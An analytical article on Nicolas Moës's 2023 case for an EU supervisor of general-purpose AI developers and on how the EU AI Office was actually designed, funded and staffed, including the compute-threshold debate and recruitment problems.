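# Nicolas Moës on the EU AI Office: its design, staffing and enforcement powers

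## Why Moës wanted a European supervisor for AI developers (2023)

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises the companies behind general-purpose AI models, the large models that run products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission set it up in 2024 to carry out part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act's rules on these models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, which made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator", according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). In 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation, it was unclear whether such an office would exist or what it could make companies do. Nicolas Moës was among those arguing that Europe needed one.

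Moës, who also goes by Nick, is a Belgian economist. He wrote his master's thesis at Oxford on designing institutions to resolve the tragedy of the commons, then worked on technology and AI policy at Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels. In 2023 he was Director for European AI Governance at another think tank, The Future Society, where he followed the drafting of the AI Act and worked on how to enforce it. He is now its executive director, according to Foresight Institute's *Nick Moës* and World Economic Forum's *Nicolas Moës*. Until 2024 he also represented Belgium on the international and European committees that write technical standards for AI.

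### The AI Act and the fight over general-purpose models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, imposed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones and required little of the rest. Such proposals go to the European Parliament and to the Council, where national governments sit. Each settles its own position, and then the two negotiate a common text in meetings called trilogues, which the Commission also attends.

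Models like the one behind ChatGPT fitted badly into this scheme because they have no single use. The final Act defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that shows significant generality, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. In 2023 people usually called roughly the same thing a "foundation model". *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, a Stanford University analysis by Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, identifies the Parliament's June 2023 position as the first formal EU position to cover such models. The Parliament's position made no distinction between providers, the companies that develop models and place them on the market.

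Spain, which chaired the Council that autumn, pushed a graduated version with stricter duties for more powerful models. Germany, France and Italy refused, and the trilogue of 10 November ended in deadlock, as Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) recounts. The three governments wanted a code of conduct for the models and binding law only for their uses. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed their change of position to pressure from their own AI companies. The Commission proposed a weaker text that kept the graduated approach, and the negotiators reached a deal in December. The finished Act was published in July 2024. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) shows that the GPAI duties began to apply in August 2025, a year before enforcement, and that the last rules for high-risk AI follow in August 2028, after a delay that lawmakers agreed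 in 2026.

Moës made his case just before the deadlock, in a blueprint The Future Society published on 27 September 2023 and in an interview in early November, during the week of the UK's AI Safety Summit.

### "Asking students to grade their own homework"

In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, Moës began by saying that AI companies tell the public that their technology carries significant and widespread risks and that they welcome oversight, but then refuse to let third parties examine their work. According to him, the companies argued that governments lack the expertise, so each company should assess its own safety in private. The homework comparison refers to this self-assessment.

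Moës used the summit as his example. Few independent civil society groups were there, and by his account it produced commitments that companies had written for themselves and would assess themselves. He wanted an outside party able to understand the models, cross-examine the evidence and stop "dangerous and reckless developments". A consultant hired by the company can read the evidence, but only a body with legal power can stop a development.

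A Google position paper of October 2023, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, supports much of the charge against the companies. Google accepted internal red-teaming, in which a company's own staff attack a model to find its faults. But it said external testing before and after release, regardless of identified risk, was unworkable, and it wanted access to its systems to remain "a measure of last resort". Its reasons deserve some weight, since qualified testers were scarce, the industry had no settled standards for such tests, and an outside tester might see the secrets of several competing firms. Google also accepted that regulators could check whether a company's self-assessment met the law. It was therefore refusing routine outside testing rather than all scrutiny, and the paper gives only one company's position.

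Some developers have since become more open to outside scrutiny. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive now wants third-party evaluators. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. It is less clear how much such access benefits the public. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR examined internal evidence and freely published its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping competitors. That may well be true, but readers still cannot check the conclusions. The arrangement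 also depends on the company's consent, which a supervisor with legal powers would not need.

### Why a panel of experts would not do

Moës criticised a rival proposal for an International Panel on AI Safety, which Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and Inflection, made in the *Financial Times* on 19 October 2023. They modelled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, with computer scientists and researchers regularly evaluating the state of AI, its risks and its likely timelines. "It's too weak," Moës told The Innovator, comparing the proposal to studying a fire while the room is burning.

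Moës did not object to studying AI's risks, but he wanted "a stronger, first-response approach" in parallel because AI was already doing harm at scale with nobody accountable for it. The present risks he listed included bias, misinformation and the erosion of copyright and privacy. He also did not think ignorance was the main obstacle. His organisation had started holding workshops with technical staff at large AI companies in 2022, and he reported that they were sincerely afraid of losing control of autonomous systems and of malicious users causing a pandemic or a nuclear war. He said some were depressed and others were quitting. His account is anecdotal and outsiders cannot check it, but it explains his view that another report on the danger would change little if the people building the systems already believe in it.

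The fire comparison undersells what a panel could do. In 2023 experts disagreed widely about how large the risks were, and settling some of that disagreement would help a supervisor decide which tests to demand. The EU now wants both a panel and a supervisor. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described EU backing for an initiative, led by Finland and Norway and signed by 20 other countries, to create an international body that monitors AI safety. The Commission's technology chief promised at the same time to keep enforcing the EU's own rules.

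### Who pays for decisions made upstream

The other half of Moës's case was economic. He counted "less than a dozen" upstream companies providing very capable foundation models, and named Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and "maybe Baidu". He placed Europe's established businesses downstream, among the firms that build products on the models or simply use them. France had Mistral, but he thought it was far behind the larger companies in products and staying power.

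The upstream companies choose the training data, decide how to handle copyrighted material and bias, and determine whether a model can help somebody design a bioweapon. A downstream customer cannot change these choices, and no single customer is big enough to bargain over them. If the law does not impose duties on the upstream companies, responsibility for accidents and violations of fundamental rights falls on the customer by default. Moës called this unfair, because the customer did not create the risk, and counterproductive, because the customer cannot reduce it. He added that providers can alter a model at will through updates after a customer has adopted it, which he said breaks procurement rules at many European companies.

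European small businesses had the same complaint. In *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance pointed to the draft Act's requirements for risk management and quality management. A small firm building on someone else's model could not guarantee that the developer had met them, and would depend entirely on the developer's good faith. This argument is about complying with the Act, but Moës used the word "liability", which also suggests being sued for damages. He did not separate the two, and the argument is stronger for compliance.

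He also overstated it a little, because downstream firms do control which model they buy, what they let the product do, and whether a person checks the output. Google relied on this in its paper, arguing that safety depends on the specific use and that the Act should therefore regulate GPAI only in high-risk applications. That is reasonable for many harms. For example, whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly depends a good deal on how the employer uses it. But if a model can help design a bioweapon, a bank or carmaker that uses its own copy carefully does nothing to stop other people with access from misusing theirs. Moës has the better argument about dangers like that, because rules that start at the point of use come too late to prevent them.

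The final Act puts duties on both GPAI providers and downstream companies. Every provider must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give downstream companies the information they need to understand the model's abilities and limits, as *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains. Under Commission guidance of July 2025, a downstream company that modifies a model takes over the provider's role only in certain cases, which the law firm CMS describes in *General-purpose AI models*.

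### Three tiers and about ten firms

Rules that bound upstream companies would have to specify which ones they covered. In The Future Society's 2023 blueprint, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, Moës and his colleague Frank Ryan separated GPAI models from the generative AI products that companies build on them. They then split the models into two types and scaled the duties to the risk.

| Blueprint tier | Providers in 2023 | Proposed duties | Nearest class in the final Act |
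|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI systems | over 400 | the fewest | outside the GPAI classes |
| Type-I GPAI models | about 14 | part of the full list | GPAI model |
| Type-II GPAI models (cutting-edge) | about 10 | the full list | GPAI model with systemic risk |

Six of the Type-II companies are also among the 14 with Type-I models, so the two upper tiers together cover about 18 firms. Only about ten would have faced the full list of duties, which matches the "less than a dozen" in the interview and is at most one in forty of the more than 400 companies selling generative AI. Moës could therefore ask for demanding supervision and still say, with some justification, that nearly all of Europe's AI businesses would escape the heaviest duties.

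Type-I and Type-II models differ in generality, meaning the range of things they can do. Moës and Ryan held that generality predicts risk quite well. Since nobody had a ready way to measure it, they proposed using training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, as a proxy.

The Act similarly divides GPAI models into two classes. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) sets out the test for the upper class, GPAI models with systemic risk. These models have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Providers in this class must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.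 Other GPAI providers mostly have disclosure duties.

At first, few companies had models above the compute threshold. When the Act entered into force in August 2024, Bommasani and colleagues counted eight such models from seven developers: Google, Meta, OpenAI, Mistral, NVIDIA, ByteDance and Inflection. The number is close to what Moës expected, but only Google, Meta and OpenAI were also on his list. The count includes Mistral, which he had dismissed, and omits Anthropic and Microsoft, which he had named. Developers tend to keep their training compute secret, so the count relied on outside estimates and may have missed some models. Even so, a compute threshold can evidently select different firms from those an informed observer considers important.

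The number of models has also grown quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives about 30 public models above the line in April 2025 and forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with the caution that these totals do not translate directly into models covered by the Act. A supervisor might still oversee only a few companies, but it would have far more models to examine than the 2023 figures suggested.

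### Google's objection to counting compute

In its paper, Google opposed sorting models by size. It argued that more compute goes with more capability only while the model's architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same, and developers change all of these constantly. Smaller models such as LLaMA and Mistral 7B were already performing surprisingly well. Google also distinguished capability from risk, arguing that two models trained with equal compute would not be equally dangerous if only one had careful data checks and continuous safety testing. It preferred performance tests, like crash tests for cars, with the details worked out in a code of practice.

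The blueprint, published a few weeks earlier, anticipated this objection. Moës and Ryan called compute an approximation, to be updated over time until better metrics existed. It was a practical measure because compute is a major cost, so developers know the figure and can predict it. A supervisor can also use a compute budget to decide which training runs to watch before the model exists, whereas a benchmark, like a crash test, needs a finished product. Google conceded that good benchmarks for models were "still very nascent".

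Google's pair of models is a weaker objection than it looks, because a threshold only determines whom to inspect. Both models would go to the supervisor, and the careful developer would have better evidence to show. Google's objection does hold for dangerous models that fall below the threshold. ESM3, for example, is a biology model trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still put it in the systemic-risk category. The Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office. The Commission can also change the threshold itself, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes. The law can therefore address Google's objection,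 but only if the Commission notices the model.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress and said that compute tracks the frontier less well than outsiders assume, which is close to what Google had said in 2023. Yet Anthropic recommends lowering the legal threshold to 10²⁵, where the EU already has it, and also looking at capabilities and the speed of AI research. No single number has emerged as the better metric that the blueprint was waiting for. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after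 the first stage of its training, leaves out whatever the later stage of reinforcement learning adds. Compute looks defensible as a first filter but poor as the only one, which is roughly how Moës and Ryan had presented it.

### Upstream rules without a central office

Moës's economic argument supports upstream rules but doesn't bear on who should enforce them. If the EU had adopted every upstream duty he wanted and left enforcement to the 27 member states, European companies would still have been freed of responsibility for choices made in California.

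The homework argument goes further, since it implies that the company must not control its examiner. But that examiner could be a national authority or an independent auditor with a legal right of access. Bommasani and colleagues favoured access for third-party auditors but found no such right in the final Act. The complaint about the expert panel implies that the examiner must also be able to intervene, which rules out a purely advisory body but still doesn't require a European one.

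Moës spelled out the case for a single European office less than the rest of his argument, so it has to be inferred from the numbers involved and from bargaining power. About ten companies sell much the same models in every member state. If 27 authorities each examined those models, they would repeat the same work and compete for the few people able to do it, and a small country's regulator would have little leverage over firms that Moës called "the kingmakers". Updates make these problems worse, because a model can change after an authority has finished examining it. This seems to me a sound inference from his premises and probably the strongest argument for the office. The drawback is that if the single supervisor is timid or short of staff, no other authority makes up for it.

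A central body was the less controversial half of the package. In *FLI AI Act Trilogues* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asked for a new EU agency that would talk to GPAI providers about planned releases. Google also welcomed efforts towards an AI Office that would make compliance consistent, though it resisted external tests. Agence Europe reported that even France, Germany and Italy proposed a European body to take charge of AI governance and draw up guidelines, in the same paper that rejected binding rules for foundation models. Groups that otherwise disagreed could agree on an office, as long as they left open what it might demand of companies, how independent it would be and who would pay for it.

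## The office he described and the office the EU created (2023–2024)

Moës told The Innovator that a key question was whether the office needed to be a legal entity independent of other Commission teams, and he left the answer open. He was firm that its financing "will need to be independent". He also asked how the office would attract talent. One idea under discussion was to reuse experts from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), a technical body the Commission had created to support the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

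He didn't specify whom the funding should be independent of. In the same interview he complained that Big Tech funds 58% of the academics working on AI's social impact, so he may have been thinking mainly of companies paying for their own scrutiny. But officials who control a supervisor's budget can also make it timid. The September blueprint is little help, because in its summary The Future Society mentions additional measures for "effective enforcement" without describing them.

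### Two plans for an office

Moës described a plan that Spain proposed in October 2023 as chair of the Council. Under the plan, the AI Office would handle international issues around foundation models and generative AI, as well as big enforcement cases involving several jurisdictions. It would get involved at the local level only if there were disagreements and national authorities needed advice. In Moës's account, the plan covered which cases the office would handle but not its legal form or funding.

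The MEPs leading Parliament's work on the Act had earlier proposed a more ambitious AI Office, with its own legal personality, funding and staff. It would have replaced the AI Board, which the Act's first draft provided for to help apply the law consistently. A body with legal personality is legally separate from the institution that created it, so it can hire people, sign contracts and defend its decisions in its own name. DIGITAL SME backed the idea in *The case for an EU AI Agency*. The alliance wanted experts from the member states to issue binding decisions on technical standards and on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies test new systems. It also wanted the agency to help small firms find funding.

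Spain's division of labour survived only in part. The Commission supervises GPAI models, while national authorities generally supervise high-risk systems. A case doesn't move to the Commission just because it is big or crosses borders. The AI Board also survived, alongside the new office, but it cannot issue binding decisions in disputes between national authorities. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, regard this as a weakness, because the EU's data protection board has that power and needed it in disputes over the Irish regulator's handling of big technology companies. The gap matters less for frontier developers, whose models go to the AI Office anyway, than for the products that other companies build on those models.

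### A department inside DG CNECT

The Commission created the office by its own decision on 24 January 2024, less than seven weeks after the political deal on the Act. The decision took effect on 21 February, before the Act had passed. The European Commission's *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024) makes the office part of DG CNECT, the Commission department for communications networks, content and technology. The office follows the department's annual management plan and the Commission's internal procedures.

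The Commission created the AI Office mostly by reorganising what it already had. According to Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024), Department A of DG CNECT became the AI Office, with Lucilla Sioli as its head and Kilian Gross in charge of the most important unit. The new structure took effect on 16 June 2024 with five units, as Stieffatre reported in *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence*. It also included a scientific adviser and an adviser on international affairs.

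Two of the office's five units regulate. One works on applying the Act consistently across Europe. The other, the AI safety unit, identifies systemic risks in very capable models and develops ways to test for them, according to EUbusiness. The remaining three units fund research in AI and robotics, apply AI to problems such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis, and encourage businesses to adopt it. Within about a year the office had added a sixth unit, for AI in health and life sciences, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*.

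Most of the units promote AI, and the Commission intended the office to combine promotion with supervision. In its decision, the Commission told the office to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI" and to contribute to Europe's competitiveness. The research unit coordinates GenAI4EU, an initiative to promote the development of generative models. A European company could therefore receive help from one unit while another examines its model. That is an awkward position for a supervisor, and it could also tempt the office to be harder on the company's American competitors. But people who fund AI research probably know the technology and the researchers better than a pure regulator would.

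Legal separation wouldn't remove this conflict by itself. The agency that DIGITAL SME wanted would also have promoted AI, only from outside the Commission.

| Feature | Moës (2023) | Parliament's lead MEPs | AI Office (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | open question | own legal personality | part of DG CNECT |
| Money | must be independent | own funding | existing EU programme funds |
| Staff | reuse of ECAT's experts under discussion | own staff | DG CNECT officials and outside recruits, with ECAT helping on model tests |

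### Whose money it is

An early draft of the decision gave the office a separate budget line, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement*. The final version has no such line. DG CNECT supplies the officials from its existing staff. The Digital Europe Programme, which also funds cybersecurity and supercomputing projects, pays for outside recruits and operating costs.

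Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the national governments that asked how the Commission would redistribute the money, Kroet reported in *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (2024). The Commission replied that it was not counting on extra funding in the EU's 2021–2027 budget.

The office meets Moës's requirement if he meant independence from the AI companies, because it runs on public money, but not if he meant independence from the rest of the Commission. It competes with other programmes for a fixed sum, and the department it belongs to decides how many officials it gets.

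A supervisory fee on GPAI providers looks like the cheapest improvement the EU passed up in 2024. The EU already had a model in the DSA, under which the Commission charges the largest platforms an annual fee that rises with their number of European users and cannot exceed 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. GPAI providers pay no such fee, as Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) points out. DG CNECT also enforces the DSA, so a supervisor can have its own income without being a separate legal entity. A fee would reintroduce company money, but companies have little leverage over a charge that the law sets and that they cannot withhold.

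### The Future Society's endorsement

On 30 January 2024, six days after the Commission's decision, The Future Society urged governments and Parliament to approve the Act. Its statement *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024) listed an AI Office "within the European Commission" among the law's strengths, because the office could adapt policy as the technology advanced. The statement put more stress on the Scientific Panel, which would develop methods for evaluating high-impact AI. Moës had likewise told The Innovator that the office would have a pool of independent researchers for compliance checks. Those experts must be independent of AI providers, but the Commission appoints them.

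The Future Society did not discuss the office's legal status or funding in its endorsement. The endorsement came just before the final votes, and The Future Society warned that a replacement law would take at least two more years, so it had good reason not to dwell on flaws. The statement shows that the organisation preferred this Act to no Act, but not whether it would have preferred an agency. It carries no individual's name, so it doesn't establish Moës's own answer to the question he had raised.

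### How much autonomy the office has

Novelli and colleagues call the office's operational autonomy "ambiguous". DG CNECT's management plan steers its priorities and resources. The office must also avoid duplicating the work of other EU bodies, but there are no clear rules for resolving overlaps. They also note that the Act requires national authorities to have adequate money, staff and infrastructure, with enough people permanently available, but sets no equivalent standard for the AI Office.

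The office investigates and prepares binding decisions, but only the Commission can adopt them. A company can challenge an adopted decision in court, but outsiders may struggle to find out what the office advised and whether its superiors overruled it. Novelli and colleagues therefore want the office's contributions documented and disclosed. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) classes the office as a "quasi-agency" because it does much of an agency's work without an agency's legal independence.

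Moës wanted somebody able to stop reckless developments. The Commission now has that power, so the people who understand a model best may have to persuade political leaders who have other concerns to use it.

### The case for leaving the Commission

Pavlidis (2025), in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, argues that a stronger EU agency would make policy more coherent, improve risk assessment, help international cooperation and support Europe's technological sovereignty. Most of these benefits come from having a large central body, so a better-funded office inside the Commission could supply many of them. Pursuing sovereignty may even make an agency less impartial. Bruegel warns that a regulator trying to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology could penalise foreign companies unfairly.

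Trade provides a better argument for separation. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, object that the Commission writes and enforces the digital rules while also negotiating with foreign governments. In 2025, after US tariff threats, the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. They add that in early 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally directed the delay of a fine against Google that the competition department had already prepared.

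None of these cases involved the AI Act. The Commission still found against Apple and Meta in 2025, and it fined X €120 million under the DSA that December. But a delay that is tolerable in a competition case may make AI enforcement ineffective, because the company could replace the model in question before the decision arrives.

Bruegel uses a small game to show why giving up control could help. In it, enforcing a rule against an American company gains the EU an amount B and costs the US an amount L. If the US retaliates with tariffs, the resulting trade war costs the EU D(EU) and the US D(US), and D(EU) is larger than B. Once the US has credibly committed to retaliate, the Commission drops the case, because enforcing would leave the EU with B − D(EU), which is a loss, while dropping it leaves the EU with zero.

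Now suppose that an independent agency will enforce the rule and the Commission cannot stop it. The US then loses L if it does nothing and L + D(US) if it retaliates, so the threat no longer makes sense. Bruegel gives the example of Ofcom, the British communications regulator. The US State Department threatened the UK in January 2026 after Ofcom began investigating X, but the British government has no control over Ofcom's investigations.

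The game leaves out legislators. The US could press European governments and MEPs to weaken the AI Act itself, and an agency would have to apply the weakened law. An agency can also be formally independent without being independent in practice. Bruegel cites Koop and Hanretty, who compared competition authorities in 30 OECD countries and found that formally independent ones had a better reputation for quality. But it also cites Ma, who found that the benefit of formal independence to antitrust enforcement disappeared when governments kept some control in practice.

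### The case for staying

The Commission could start quickly. The EU legally established its Anti-Money Laundering Authority in June 2024, and Bruegel expects it to need about four years to become fully operational. On that timetable, an AI agency founded with the Act would have been ready in mid-2028, almost two years after the GPAI rules became enforceable. Speed was a good reason to begin inside the Commission but is a weaker reason to remain there, since the anti-money-laundering body began as a Commission task force and the European Chemicals Agency started with experts moved out of the Commission's research centre.

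The Commission also had experience investigating and fining technology companies, and the EU cannot freely hand such powers to an agency. In its 1958 Meroni ruling, the EU's top court limited agencies to clearly defined executive powers. It loosened the rule in 2014 to allow some discretion within precise limits. Bruegel treats testing models, requesting information and investigating as technical work that an agency could do. Deciding which companies face the strictest duties, or whether a provider has reduced a risk enough, takes more judgement and is harder to delegate.

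The legal obstacle is therefore smallest for the work Moës had emphasised, understanding the models and cross-examining the evidence. An agency could do this work and publish its findings while the Commission kept the final decision. Novelli and colleagues favour a similar hybrid, with a Commission department working alongside one or more arm's-length agencies. Such an arrangement would at least make it visible when political leaders rejected their experts' conclusions.

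Keeping enforcement in one institution should also help teams cooperate. Zenner and Koomen are not persuaded, because the AI Office and the teams enforcing the DSA and DMA have struggled to coordinate on shared problems such as deepfakes.

Cost is harder to overcome. Bertuzzi reports in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) that national governments have been unwilling to finance an expensive new body. Zenner and Koomen would get round this by converting an existing agency that manages EU health and digital programmes into a Digital Enforcement Agency that also covers GPAI providers. The Commission's enforcement teams would supply the expertise.

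Bruegel recommends an independent agency for the DSA but not yet for the AI Act. Lawmakers added the GPAI rules in a hurry after ChatGPT appeared, and the Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, before all of it applied. Bruegel argues that while the rules keep changing, the Commission needs its AI experts in-house to help rewrite them. That argument was strong in 2024, but it becomes less convincing the longer it is used to justify waiting, because AI shows no sign of stabilising and the Commission is already under pressure.

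The Act requires the EU to assess in 2029 whether it needs an agency to fix problems with enforcement. The EU's next long-term budget starts in 2028, a year too early for that assessment to influence it. Koomen told Bertuzzi that if the EU misses the current budget negotiations, the next opportunity will come in seven years.

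## Finding and keeping technical staff (2024–2026)

The office needed people who could examine AI models. Moës had mentioned in 2023 the option of reusing ECAT's experts. He told The Innovator that they had already passed vetting and had a reputation for being independent and talented enough to do red-teaming. He thought the same of other expert pools that the EU had assembled for its digital laws.

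ECAT could help the office get started, and it did eventually help with model tests, but it couldn't replace recruitment. Someone who can audit a platform's recommendation algorithm can't necessarily tell whether a chatbot would help a terrorist grow a virus, and every expert the office borrows from ECAT is one fewer for enforcing the DSA.

### What the work involves

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, lists what the office can demand from a provider, including technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on the model. If questions remain, staff can test the model themselves through an API, which lets outside software use it, and can ask for the source code. They can also question the company about its own tests and safeguards.

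A generalist official can check that a provider's paperwork is complete, but not that it is correct. If a provider reports that its model failed a set of hacking tasks, staff have to judge whether the tasks were hard enough, whether the testers gave the model the tools a real attacker would have, and whether they tested the version the company sells. If the answers are unconvincing, staff have to design their own tasks and run them many times, because a model can fail at one attempt and succeed at the next. They then have to defend the result against engineers who know the model far better than they do.

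### Testing the 58% claim

People with these skills often have ties to the companies they would inspect. Moës complained that Big Tech funds 58% of faculty working on AI's social impact. He gave no source, but the figure and description match *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's.

Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among the 49 professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics or AI's social impact since 2015, 19 had received such funding, 14 had not, and 16 disclosed too little to tell. The 58% figure is 19 out of the 33 whose funding status was known.

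Moës claims much more than that. The professors had taken company money at some point in their careers, but not necessarily in 2023. They all worked in computer science departments at four elite North American universities, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalising to all academics. Even for those four departments, the true share could be from 39% to 71%, depending on the 16 unknowns. Ethics researchers were also no more likely to have taken company money than AI professors in general, of whom 48 out of 83 (also 58%) had done so. The study does support the more modest claim that company money is common where a regulator would look for AI experts.

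A stricter definition of independence would leave almost nobody to hire. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted funding during a professor's training and any past job at one of the companies, including internships, 32 of the 33 professors had a tie. Yet some people wanted the office to recruit staff with company experience. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, praised the UK's institute for testing AI models because within three months it had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. For permanent staff, banning current payments and shareholdings seems more sensible than banning anyone who has ever worked for a developer.

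### The headcount

In May 2024 the Commission said that the office would employ 140 people. This was a target, although later accounts sometimes treat it as the office's size at the time. Euronews (2024) reported that about 80 of the 140 still had to be recruited. By December the office had about 85 people, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). Axel Voss, a German MEP who had helped negotiate the Act, complained that the Commission had promised 80 extra staff for the Act a year earlier and now seemed to be spreading them over other work, such as international coordination.

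Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that by autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 people and planned to add 35 by the end of the year. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that in November it was seeking another 53. Those posts were for centralising enforcement and running a regulatory sandbox, so not all 53 hires would test models. The Commission had also just proposed giving the office new work, including supervising AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model.

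The next official figure came in 2026, when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, answered a question from a Polish MEP. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The office had taken about two years to reach the total announced in May 2024 and was probably still short of the roughly 160 planned for the end of 2025.

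The safety unit matters most for frontier developers, and other figures for it differ slightly. Just before enforcement began, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates cutting-edge models. In late September the *New York Times* put the safety unit at about 40, according to Uuk. Both figures are almost certainly for the same unit. A few departures, or a different way of counting temporary or administrative staff, would explain the gap.

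McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported for the Associated Press on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all of them had joined the safety unit, it would have had nearly 80 people by September, about twice the number the *New York Times* found. Either the 38 were going to other units, they had not yet started, or the Commission was presenting its existing safety unit as a new team.

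### Two empty chairs

The office also spent a long time without its technical leaders. By June 2024 it had filled every senior post except head of the AI safety unit and chief scientific adviser, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). The adviser was to lead the scientific work on GPAI models, especially testing and evaluation, according to the job advertisement cited by Euronews (2025).

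The safety unit got its head, Matthieu Delescluse, after a year and a half. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, describes him as having two decades of experience in digital policy. The lead scientific adviser's post took more than two years to fill. The European Commission announced in August 2026, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, had taken it. He works on the verification and control of stochastic systems, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Roughly, that means working out whether a system that behaves partly at random will stay within set limits, which is a good background for the job. But the office had hired most of its safety unit by the time he arrived,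 and Petropoulos and Reddel had warned in 2024 that the adviser would strongly influence hiring and that, without a well-qualified one, the office would struggle to attract scientists.

### Pay, passports and the British comparison

Transformer found several reasons for the slow recruitment. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax. That is decent pay for an academic, but technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million. Hiring took several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Recruits had to be EU citizens, and the pool of European experts was small. Many of them had moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The office also faced political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, although András Baneth, a consultant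 on EU staffing, doubted that any formal rule required it.

The office still attracted some good people. The safety unit's first member, Jan Brauner, was a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, and others came from Google and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. Keeping staff was harder, and at least two left for the British institute in 2025. Transformer's figures from that autumn suggest why the institute was attractive.

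| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | more than 125 | about 250, of whom about 90 technical |
| Funding | €46.5 million | £100 million at the start |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | nearly all nationalities, for many technical jobs |
| Pay | rigid EU scales | can exceed normal civil service pay |
| Law to enforce | AI Act | none |

The British sum is well over twice the European one, though the two may not cover the same period or costs. The staff totals aren't quite comparable either, because several of the AI Office's units promote AI or fund research. It is fairer to compare the institute's roughly 90 technical staff with the 40 people in the EU's safety unit, and the British still have about twice as many.

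The institute can put its people on research and doesn't have to build legal cases. That difference justifies the office hiring lawyers as well as scientists, but not having fewer scientists than the institute. As a regulator, the office has to cover every provider the law covers, and its findings have to survive a challenge in court, while a research institute can skip a model when it is busy.

The EU can't close the pay gap, since even doubled salaries would be far below what the companies offer. The delays look much easier to fix. The British institute's founders freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy, and the Commission could presumably answer candidates within weeks if it made these posts a priority.

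### How many people would be enough

Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for GPAI supervision by 2030, but does not give the calculation behind the number. If the safety unit does most of that supervision now, it would need to add about 30 people a year to reach 160. It has grown by about 20 a year since 2024, so the target would require a faster pace of hiring, but not an impossible one.

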